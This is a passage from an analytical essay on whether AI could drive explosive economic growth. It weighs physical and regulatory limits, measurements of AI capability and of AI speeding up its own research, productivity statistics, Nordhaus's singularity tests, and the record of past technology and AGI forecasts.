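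This is a strong argument against a literal singularity, but it does little to rule out very fast growth. If each generation is 50% better than the last and the generation time falls from a year to a month, AI improves by 50% a year at first and 130-fold a year afterwards. Ord also warns that measurements could not show which kind of growth is under way. Monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit both a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time and one that always stays finite.

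### Construction, energy, regulation and demand

The feedback loop for the whole economy is slower than the one for software because it requires constructing buildings and machines. For output to grow by 30% a year for long, the stock of factories, power stations and equipment has to grow at about the same rate. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for decades, largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. If a plant takes three years to build, an economy growing at 30% a year will be 2.2 times as large when the plants it starts today are finished, and it has to start enough of them to supply that larger economy. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly in their model, and they point out that AI could help with the building, but no large economy has tried to expand at that speed.

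Energy constraints allow a long economic boom, but not an endless one. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that if energy use grew by 15% a year, waste heat would raise the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 67 years. Serious trouble would come much sooner, because energy use would reach about 100 times today's level in about 30 years. That would heat the planet roughly as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, unless the energy came from sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway.

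The date depends on the unlikely assumption that all energy use grows by 15% a year from the start. Nachtrieb and Smith take that rate from the recent growth of data centres, which used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If data centres alone grew that fast, they would take about 40 years to match today's total energy use. American output has also kept growing since the 1970s while energy use per person has fallen. Physical limits therefore rule out centuries of explosive growth, but not a decade or two. Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion about land, since cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of the habitable surface.

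Regulation could matter sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could hold AI back for decades, because the gains from abandoning the restrictions would be so large. They mention that Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home between the 1780s and the 1840s by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines. Smugglers got both out. But Britain was trying to stop other countries from getting a technology they wanted, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a government can limit the use of AI in its own hospitals, courts and building sites, which it can inspect. Such limits could slow growth even if they only reserved a few essential tasks for humans.

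People might also want some things only from other people. Audiences still watch human chess tournaments, even though a computer can beat any champion. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if people insisted on human work for a quarter of tasks, with σ at one third, output could still rise eightfold. That assumes every displaced worker moves into the remaining jobs and does them equally well. If no workers moved, output would only double. To count as explosive growth, an eightfold rise would have to happen within about eight years, which is very little time to retrain most of the workforce.

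### Which premises history can test

American data since the 1930s support the claim that ideas get harder to find, which these models already include. The evidence is weaker for the other historical premise, that growth once accelerated because higher output led to more people. The ancient population figures are poor, and an explanation based on separate revolutions fits them about as well. Davidson also considered whether growth stopped accelerating because research became harder, not because birth rates fell. He rejected this because growth in the models he examined keeps accelerating if population continues to rise with output, even with research as hard as it is now. The historical record cannot confirm this modeling result, since birth rates fell in every country that became rich.

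History offers no example of a sudden abundance of researchers. The 23-fold rise in American research effort since the 1930s averaged about 4% a year, and the new researchers got laboratories and equipment too. Estimates of how much research adds to growth therefore come from periods when thinking and experiments expanded together, and they can't show what would happen if thinking became 100 times more abundant in a few years while the number of laboratories barely changed.

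No earlier machine has been able to replace people at nearly every task. The lack of acceleration after electricity and computers is good evidence about technologies that do only some tasks, but much weaker evidence about AI that can do almost all of them, which is the kind the case for explosive growth requires. The feedback loop in AI research is the easiest part of the argument to test, because developers can complete a cycle in months and record how much computing power each improvement took. A single cycle of the loop through factories and power stations would take years.

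## What measurements of AI show so far

Researchers have several years of data on what AI systems can do, what they cost to run and how much they speed up AI research. On most of these measures, AI is improving faster than the technologies in the historical records. AI's effect on finished software looks much smaller, and researchers cannot yet identify a clear effect on national output.

### How long a task AI can complete

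METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates them by their time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and AI systems usually finish much sooner. To find it, METR pays specialists to do most of its hundred-odd tasks and times them, then has each AI system attempt every task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve to the results. It can be written as

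probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. A long horizon can therefore coexist with frequent failures on fairly short jobs.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measured the time horizon of AI models, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model can complete it about half the time. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of a few minutes, and its o3 model reached about 110 minutes in 2025. Later measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic gave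 a doubling time of about four months.

Estimates for individual models are less certain than the trend. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, then at 3 hours 34 minutes on a larger set of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models this way, most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error, which shows how wide those margins are. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised some recent estimates.

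The best systems now exceed the range that METR's test can measure reliably. METR has warned since May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The tasks in its original study ran only up to 16 hours, so any estimate of a much longer horizon would depend on the shape of the fitted curve rather than on observed successes and failures.

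It's also unclear whether the trend is still exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results for models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one. But exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so a drop since then from seven months to four would count against it. The trend could also be the early part of an S-curve.

### AI beside older technologies

Doubling times allow a rough comparison with older trends.

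| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| American income per person | 1870–2024 | 39 years |
| Light bought per pound in Britain | 1900–1950 | 10 years |
| Capacity of Atlantic cables | 1866–2017 | 3.3 years |
| Computing per dollar | 1940–2014 | 20 months |
| Efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | 9 months |
| METR time horizon | 2019–2025 | 7 months |
| Computing used to train leading AI models | since 2010 | 5 to 6 months |

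The figure for computing per dollar comes from Nordhaus (2017), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He writes that the cost of a computation fell by 53% a year, but he probably means that computing per dollar rose by 53% a year. Over 74 years, a 53% annual fall would cut the cost by a factor of 10^24, which is more than the entire scale of his chart.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers more kinds of test than METR's horizon. Developers rarely run every model on the same tests, so Epoch estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the known scores. The top score on the index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since 2024 it has risen by 14 or 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier pace.

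These points have no natural zero, so it makes no sense to say that the index grew by 11%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead interprets them in terms of training computation. Across models, the score rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in computation. More computation and better methods are together equivalent to increasing training computation 12- to 15-fold a year, which would add 16 to 18 points a year, close to the actual trend. The steady rise in the index has therefore required exponential growth in what developers put in.

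### The price of a fixed capability

For AI, the nearest equivalent to the price of light is the price of reaching a fixed score on a test. Stanford's AI Index reported that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) between November 2022 and October 2024, or roughly 19-fold a year. Epoch compared several tests in 2025 and found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked at the cost of running whole tests and found that it fell only 5- to 10-fold a year.

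Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure the price per token or the cost of a task. Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which uses more tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold but a model uses five times as many tokens, the cost of the task only halves. Epoch's steepest price declines also come from short periods, which makes them poor guides to the long run.

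Even a fivefold yearly fall in price is far faster than any in the record for light. But a test score is a less reliable unit than a lumen, because developers can train a cheap model to do well on a familiar test without making it equally good at other work. Many customers also move to the newest and most expensive models, so their bills may not fall.

### Why capability is a poor measure of living conditions

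METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do every job. The specialists who were timed were new to the problem, and an experienced employee would often finish the tasks sooner. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear instructions and answers a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons for those tasks grew in a similar way, but from very different levels.

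A doubling of the horizon also doesn't double the work AI can do. Suppose a firm's tasks take people anywhere from one minute to about 1,000 hours, with the same amount of work in each doubling of length. That range spans 16 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon brings about 6% of the work within reach. With a doubling every four months, the share would rise by nearly 19 percentage points a year. That is very fast, but the share grows linearly while the horizon grows exponentially. The estimate also assumes that the firm's work is as tidy as METR's tasks and that a 50% success rate is good enough.

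As with light, falling AI prices save a firm little once AI is a small part of its costs, unless the firm finds new uses for it. How much the firm gains from those uses depends on the weak links in the rest of its work.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The theories of explosive growth rely heavily on AI improving AI, and most of the evidence on this comes from the companies themselves.

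| Measure | Figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level by mid-2026 | Anthropic |
| Speed-up estimated by Anthropic's own staff | About fourfold in spring 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing spent on internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 | OpenAI |
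| Speed-up estimated by technical workers | 1.4- to 2-fold in early 2026 | METR |

Anthropic used its own models to judge how much work Claude was leading, and humans still supervised that work. The rise from 1% to 26% is large enough that some of it is probably real, but it doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If AI finished 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The rise is therefore compatible with Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), which reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress due to AI.

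OpenAI's hundredfold rise is hard to interpret without the starting level, which could have been tiny. Workers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up are also weak evidence. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

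Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This requires

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The last number is the 6.5 points from Epoch's index. For the product of the three numbers to exceed 1, the middle number must exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

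Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models whose scores are 16 points apart to see how close AI is to this threshold. When the earlier model came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. If engineers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, their productivity has grown by a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 9%, per point. They would have to be more than nine times as productive to meet the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it is getting stronger.

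That conclusion is reasonable but fragile. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. That figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, which a 9% gain would pass. A twofold speed-up, the top of METR's survey range, gives only about 4% a point, which is below the threshold under either estimate. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity rose by half over the first ten points, then reached four times its starting level over the last six, the recent gain would be about 18% a point.

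Even if AI progress passed the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that one's computation to zero, the total would fall only by half, and progress would then stall until someone improved the other. Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they help. Cunningham and colleagues think progress could accelerate in work that computers can easily check, such as programming and mathematics, without a similar acceleration in the abilities that matter to most of the economy.

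### From more code to more useful software

Programming is one of the first places to look for AI's effect on output, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) at 2.09 times their baseline. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

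The weak-links argument predicts this pattern, because someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and persuade people to use the result. The extra code may still have had value. Downloads miss software that firms write for themselves, and a better version of an existing program can help its users without attracting new ones. Still, measuring AI's economic effect by lines of code or pull requests will probably overstate it by a wide margin.

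### American productivity

The broadest measure is labour productivity, or output per hour of work. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), preliminary official figures published on 5 November show that productivity in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. It was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, which is a better guide because quarterly figures are erratic. The same release revised the second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%.

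Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. This returns growth to about its average since 1947, which was 2.1% according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in September.

Some economists already credit AI with contributing to productivity growth. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who concluded that AI was making a large contribution because output in information and communication technology was rising while employment there fell. However, these industries also sell AI and the equipment it runs on, so spending on AI can raise their output whether or not the customers benefit. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives a more sceptical account, in which only about 13% of working-age adults use generative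 AI every day.

Productivity growth slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, while AI was getting better and spreading, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish newspaper report. That timing doesn't fit a simple story in which AI caused the revival. The J-curve could explain the slowdown, but so could an AI effect that is still small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5% a year, which would be hard to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

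### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In a 2017 draft, later published as a journal article (Nordhaus 2021), Nordhaus proposed tests for whether the economy is approaching explosive growth. He defines an economic singularity as growth above 20% a year, a lower threshold than Davidson's 30%.

His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", which means computers, software and similar assets. Information capital improves rapidly, while labour doesn't. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, labour becomes a weak link, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. If it is above 1, firms rely increasingly on information capital, and growth accelerates because the economy can produce more of that capital. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology improving by 10% a year, growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rose rapidly, even though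 labour's share of income fell towards zero.

Each of his six tests looks for a sign of this process. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of them.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
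| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | Negative | Not tracked |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official figures are missing rapid productivity growth | Negative | Not tracked |

Nordhaus judged that a singularity was about a century away or more, even based on the two positive signs. In his model, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share had recently been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100.

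Repeating that calculation with the latest figures still gives a date in the 2090s. Labour's share of business output was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, which leaves 47% for everything else. At Nordhaus's rate, that 47% would take another 70 years to reach 80%. Capital's share has risen since he wrote, but at roughly the pace he expected.

"Strong evidence" in the Stanford table is weaker than it sounds, because a share that keeps rising as it did before modern AI can earn that rating. Capital's share of income did so. The researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019, then compare recent values with the range they would expect if the measure had stayed at its 2010 level. A value in the top 5% of that range counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15% as mild. The researchers chose this baseline deliberately because they regard a persistent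 trend as evidence too, but such a trend cannot show that AI has changed anything.

The lab dropped three of Nordhaus's tests. It considers two of them too hard to measure regularly, and it disagrees with him about the direction of the third. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, but the lab's researchers think highly productive machines would eventually make output grow faster than capital.

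Interest rates and energy use could also show signs of rapid growth from AI. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher interest, and a boom in machines would need more electricity. By July 2026, six of the Stanford tracker's 12 indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. Real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild since an earlier edition, but growth in output and productivity showed no break from the past. The lab behind the tracker has found no decisive evidence of a transformation.

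Nordhaus expected plenty of warning before a singularity. That is plausible if growth builds up across the whole economy, as it does in his model. If faster growth began with AI research inside a few companies, national statistics could look normal until those companies' products had spread widely. The companies hold the measurements that would give the earliest warning, such as the share of their research spending that goes to running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues could find almost no public data on that share.

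## The record of long-range forecasts and what experts now expect

Beyond the available measurements, forecasters have to extend a trend or rely on expert judgement. People have forecast technology in both ways for more than a century, so we can check how accurate they were.

### Extending the curve to infinity

Henry Adams wrote in 1904 that the power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years since 1840. At that pace, power from coal would have grown about 5,800-fold between 1900 and 2025. World coal output grew about 12-fold, from roughly 770 million tonnes a year to 9 billion. A tonne of coal also yields several times as much useful power as it did in 1900, but even with that gain, power from coal grew far less than 5,800-fold.

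The prediction Fisher and Severini quote, that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025, came from a different argument. In a 1909 essay, Adams divided history into phases and supposed that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's. If a "mechanical" phase ran for 300 years from 1600, an "electric" phase would last about 17 years and an "ethereal" one about four, bringing human thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran a century longer, the limit would come in about 2025.

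This rule can't describe a real process, because its answer depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 is about 17, so counting in years gives 17 years. The same period is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so counting in months gives five years.

Kurzweil, who expects a singularity in the 2040s, relies on milestones. One of his charts uses a list of 27, from the first stars to the internet, that his critic Modis had compiled. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned the list into a rate by dividing 1 by the number of years between each milestone and the next. The rates fit this formula almost perfectly:

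milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

The growth is therefore hyperbolic, although Kurzweil calls it exponential. The formula puts each milestone about halfway between the previous one and 2029. For example, the list puts the Industrial Revolution in 1775 and the car, the radio and modern physics in 1900, which is almost exactly halfway from 1775 to 2029. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of 20 turning points from different sources, and Korotayev found that it fits nearly the same formula, one that reaches infinity in 2027.

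Critics of such charts, including the biologist PZ Myers, object that people know more about recent events and count smaller ones as milestones. That habit alone can produce the curve. Suppose someone picks equal numbers of events from the last 100 years, the 900 years before that, and the 9,000 years before that. The gaps between events will shrink in proportion to their distance from the present, and the fitted curve will reach infinity soon after the list ends, whatever happened in history. Two people with the same habit would produce similar curves, which could explain why two independent lists agree, a result that impresses Korotayev. A list from 1900 might well have pointed to a singularity early in the twentieth century.

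The list dates the internet to 1995, and the formula puts the next milestones in about 2012, 2020 and 2024. AlexNet and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, could fill the first two places, but the method offers no way to decide whether either belongs beside the Industrial Revolution.

Korotayev himself does not expect progress to speed up around 2029. World population followed the same kind of curve, which would have reached infinity in 2026, but departed from it decades earlier. He therefore interprets the 2029 date as a sign of a turning point after which change slows, and he thinks the slowdown has already begun. He is right that a formula that reaches infinity has to fail, but the milestones can't show that slower progress comes next, because both lists end in the 1990s. His conclusion depends on the analogy with population, and measurements of research productivity are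 much better evidence about whether invention is slowing.

### How often forecasts came true

In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts rated each forecast, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or better, which Albright counted as a success. The best included cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business and television direct from satellites. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

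Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree that 90 to 95% of these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to happen. He supports this reading with the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. Odds of 5 to 1 mean a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that.

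About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication came true, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright attributes this difference to the cost of computing and communication, which was already falling steadily in 1967 and so gave forecasters a trend to extend. This fits Farmer and Lafond's finding that technologies with a falling cost tend to keep getting cheaper. Fye and colleagues (2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. In their sample, experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

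Scoring a list of forecasts doesn't show which developments the list left out. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay argued that anyone extending the trends of 1966 would have expected far more progress in materials, transport and medicine than occurred, and would have underestimated only electronics. This is compatible with Albright's 80%, because a forecaster can correctly predict that businesses will use computers without foreseeing how many other uses people will find. Kay also pointed out that automated shops were technically feasible by the 1990s but customers didn't want them.

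Forecasts of military technology have done better. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked forecasts from the 1990s for the year 2020 and rated their accuracy as quite high. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) put it at 76% or more, depending on what counts as accurate. One likely reason is that weapons take a long time to develop, so many of those in use in 2020 were already in development when the forecasters wrote. The American programme that led to the F-35 fighter, for example, began in the 1990s, and the aircraft entered service in 2015. Forecasters of AI have no comparable list of projects that will mature in 2050.

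Forecasts err in both directions. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, Odlyzko accepts that most forecasts are too optimistic, such as those of underwater cities and commuting by helicopter, but adds that mobile phones and computers surprised even some of the people who developed them.

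### Why the scores are hard to compare

Assessments of the same forecaster can differ widely. According to the futurist Andy Hines, Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his own predictions were exactly right and nearly all the rest were close. The programmer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. Kurzweil and Luu may not have graded the same predictions, but most of a gap that wide has to come from how strictly each read the wording. But independent graders can also agree fairly well. When Hines graded Kahn and Wiener's list himself, he found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

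A success rate also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were, since anyone can score 100% by predicting sunrises. Muehlhauser notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each of Kahn and Wiener's innovations was, so we have no baseline for judging whether 45% was good. Many of the forecasts were also vague. In a wider review in 2019, he concluded that most old long-range forecasts have these problems and that few include probabilities. We therefore know much less about the reliability of 30-year forecasts than about that of year-ahead forecasts of elections or wars, which researchers have tested in large tournaments.

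*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with later events and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, a distinction that is especially relevant to AI. Technical expertise helped only slightly, and specialists did no better in their own fields.

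### Misjudging AI in both directions

Researchers have often expected AI to have large effects sooner than it did. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose students had built AlexNet, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still hire radiologists, even though AI now reads some scans very well.

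Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake with test scores, underestimating how fast AI would improve. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score that any AI would achieve by June 2022 on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters predicted 13%, and the best score was 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, expected this in 2035, and its AI experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

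These errors are a good reason to lean towards faster progress on tests than the typical expert expects, but they give little reason to expect equally large surprises in hospitals or in national output, where the best-known errors have been overestimates.

### Dates for artificial general intelligence

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary partly because researchers ask different questions. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when most of them would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, assuming it happens by then, a median year of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

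The condition makes AGI sound closer than the experts think it is. Someone who holds exactly those views gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and their probability passes 50% some time after that.

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave even odds by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and is 2042 in a more recent one. The 2023 survey also asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their answer was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The 69-year gap between answers to two almost equivalent questions suggests that many researchers do not have a settled view.

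The AI Futures Project expects much earlier dates. In *AI 2027*, its scenario published in April 2025, a company builds a superhuman programmer in early 2027 and AI far beyond human ability by the end of that year. The group's members said their own median dates were somewhat later.

### Growth forecasts under advanced AI

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Each participant forecast the average yearly growth of American GDP over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050, both for the future they expected and for a scenario of rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks at no greater cost, and robots can help in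 any home or factory. The table gives the median forecasts.

| | To 2030 | To 2030 if AI progress is rapid | To 2050 | To 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

On average, economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario and 47% to a moderate one, in which AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. Their growth forecasts are high compared with the long-run rate of about 1.7% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect. The American population is growing slowly, so total growth of 3.5% would probably mean that income per person rises by about 3% a year. Income per person has not grown that fast for long at any time since 1870, even during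 the postwar boom. Still, 3.5% is far below 30%, and no group's median forecast comes close to explosive growth.

To estimate how likely participants thought very high growth was, Karger and colleagues asked each one for a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile. They fitted a bell curve to the three numbers and averaged the curves across participants. For the years up to 2050, the economists' averaged curve gives about a 1% chance of growth above 10% a year, or about 5% if AI progress is rapid. The AI experts' curve gives about a 10% chance in the rapid scenario.

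The method can't measure how likely economists think 30% growth is. An economist who gives it a 5% chance might report the same three numbers as one who gives it none, because a 90th percentile doesn't show how the highest tenth of outcomes is distributed. Researchers would have to ask for the probability directly.

### Why a date for AGI is not a growth forecast

Participants in this survey disagreed about growth mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham had argued the reverse, that people broadly agree on the economics and disagree about the AI. Karger and colleagues' result is better evidence because they measured both kinds of disagreement in the same people. But it depends on everyone having pictured the same rapid scenario. If one economist imagined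 a slightly better chatbot and another imagined robots in every factory, they would appear to disagree about economics even if they had only pictured different AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the survey and gives the economists' reasons. Many pointed out that productivity gains came decades after electricity and computers spread. Some mentioned how long it takes to build power stations and data centres, and several doubted that any rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has. Ageing and trade wars could also offset part of what AI adds. The participants with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 more often expected AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs.

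Growth forecasts also depend on how AGI is defined, so two people who both expect AGI in 2040 could make forecasts of growth in 2050 that differ tenfold. AI that met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition could do the work of lawyers and accountants but might not be able to lay bricks or care for a patient at home. In Jones and Tonetti's model, even AI that did half of all human work with infinite productivity would raise GDP by less than 50%. Spread over ten years, that gain would add at most about four percentage points to annual growth, and only for those ten years. AI that could also do manual work and research might set off the feedback loop that leads to much faster growth.

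### How much weight to give the experts

The survey had a selective sample. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and the final results include 121 of them. They invited many well-known economists, including Nobel prize winners, but only two from that group are in the sample. The questions took about eight hours on average, so the participants had thought about them, but people willing to spend that long on AI forecasts may differ from those who declined. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but this cannot correct for how interested people are in AI.

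The economists' median and the historical record also aren't independent evidence. The economists expect growth near 2.5% largely because growth has been steady through earlier technologies, which the 150-year series already shows. They add a judgement about how far AI differs from electricity or computers, but history gives no reason to think that they, or AI researchers, are especially good at such judgements. Wise found that expertise helped little, and AI researchers moved their main date by 13 years in a single year.

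For test scores and computing costs, extrapolating the trend therefore deserves more weight than a panel's opinion, at least for a few years ahead. For growth, the long record is a better starting point than a survey or a predicted date for AGI. A forecaster who departs from that record needs an argument about weak links and the research feedback loop. Surveys are useful mainly for showing how much informed people disagree about that argument.

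The forecasts for 2030 will soon be testable, though the test may not be decisive. If American growth averages 3.3% over five years instead of 2.5%, output ends up about 4% higher. A single recession could hide that difference, since American output fell by about 4% between 2007 and 2009.
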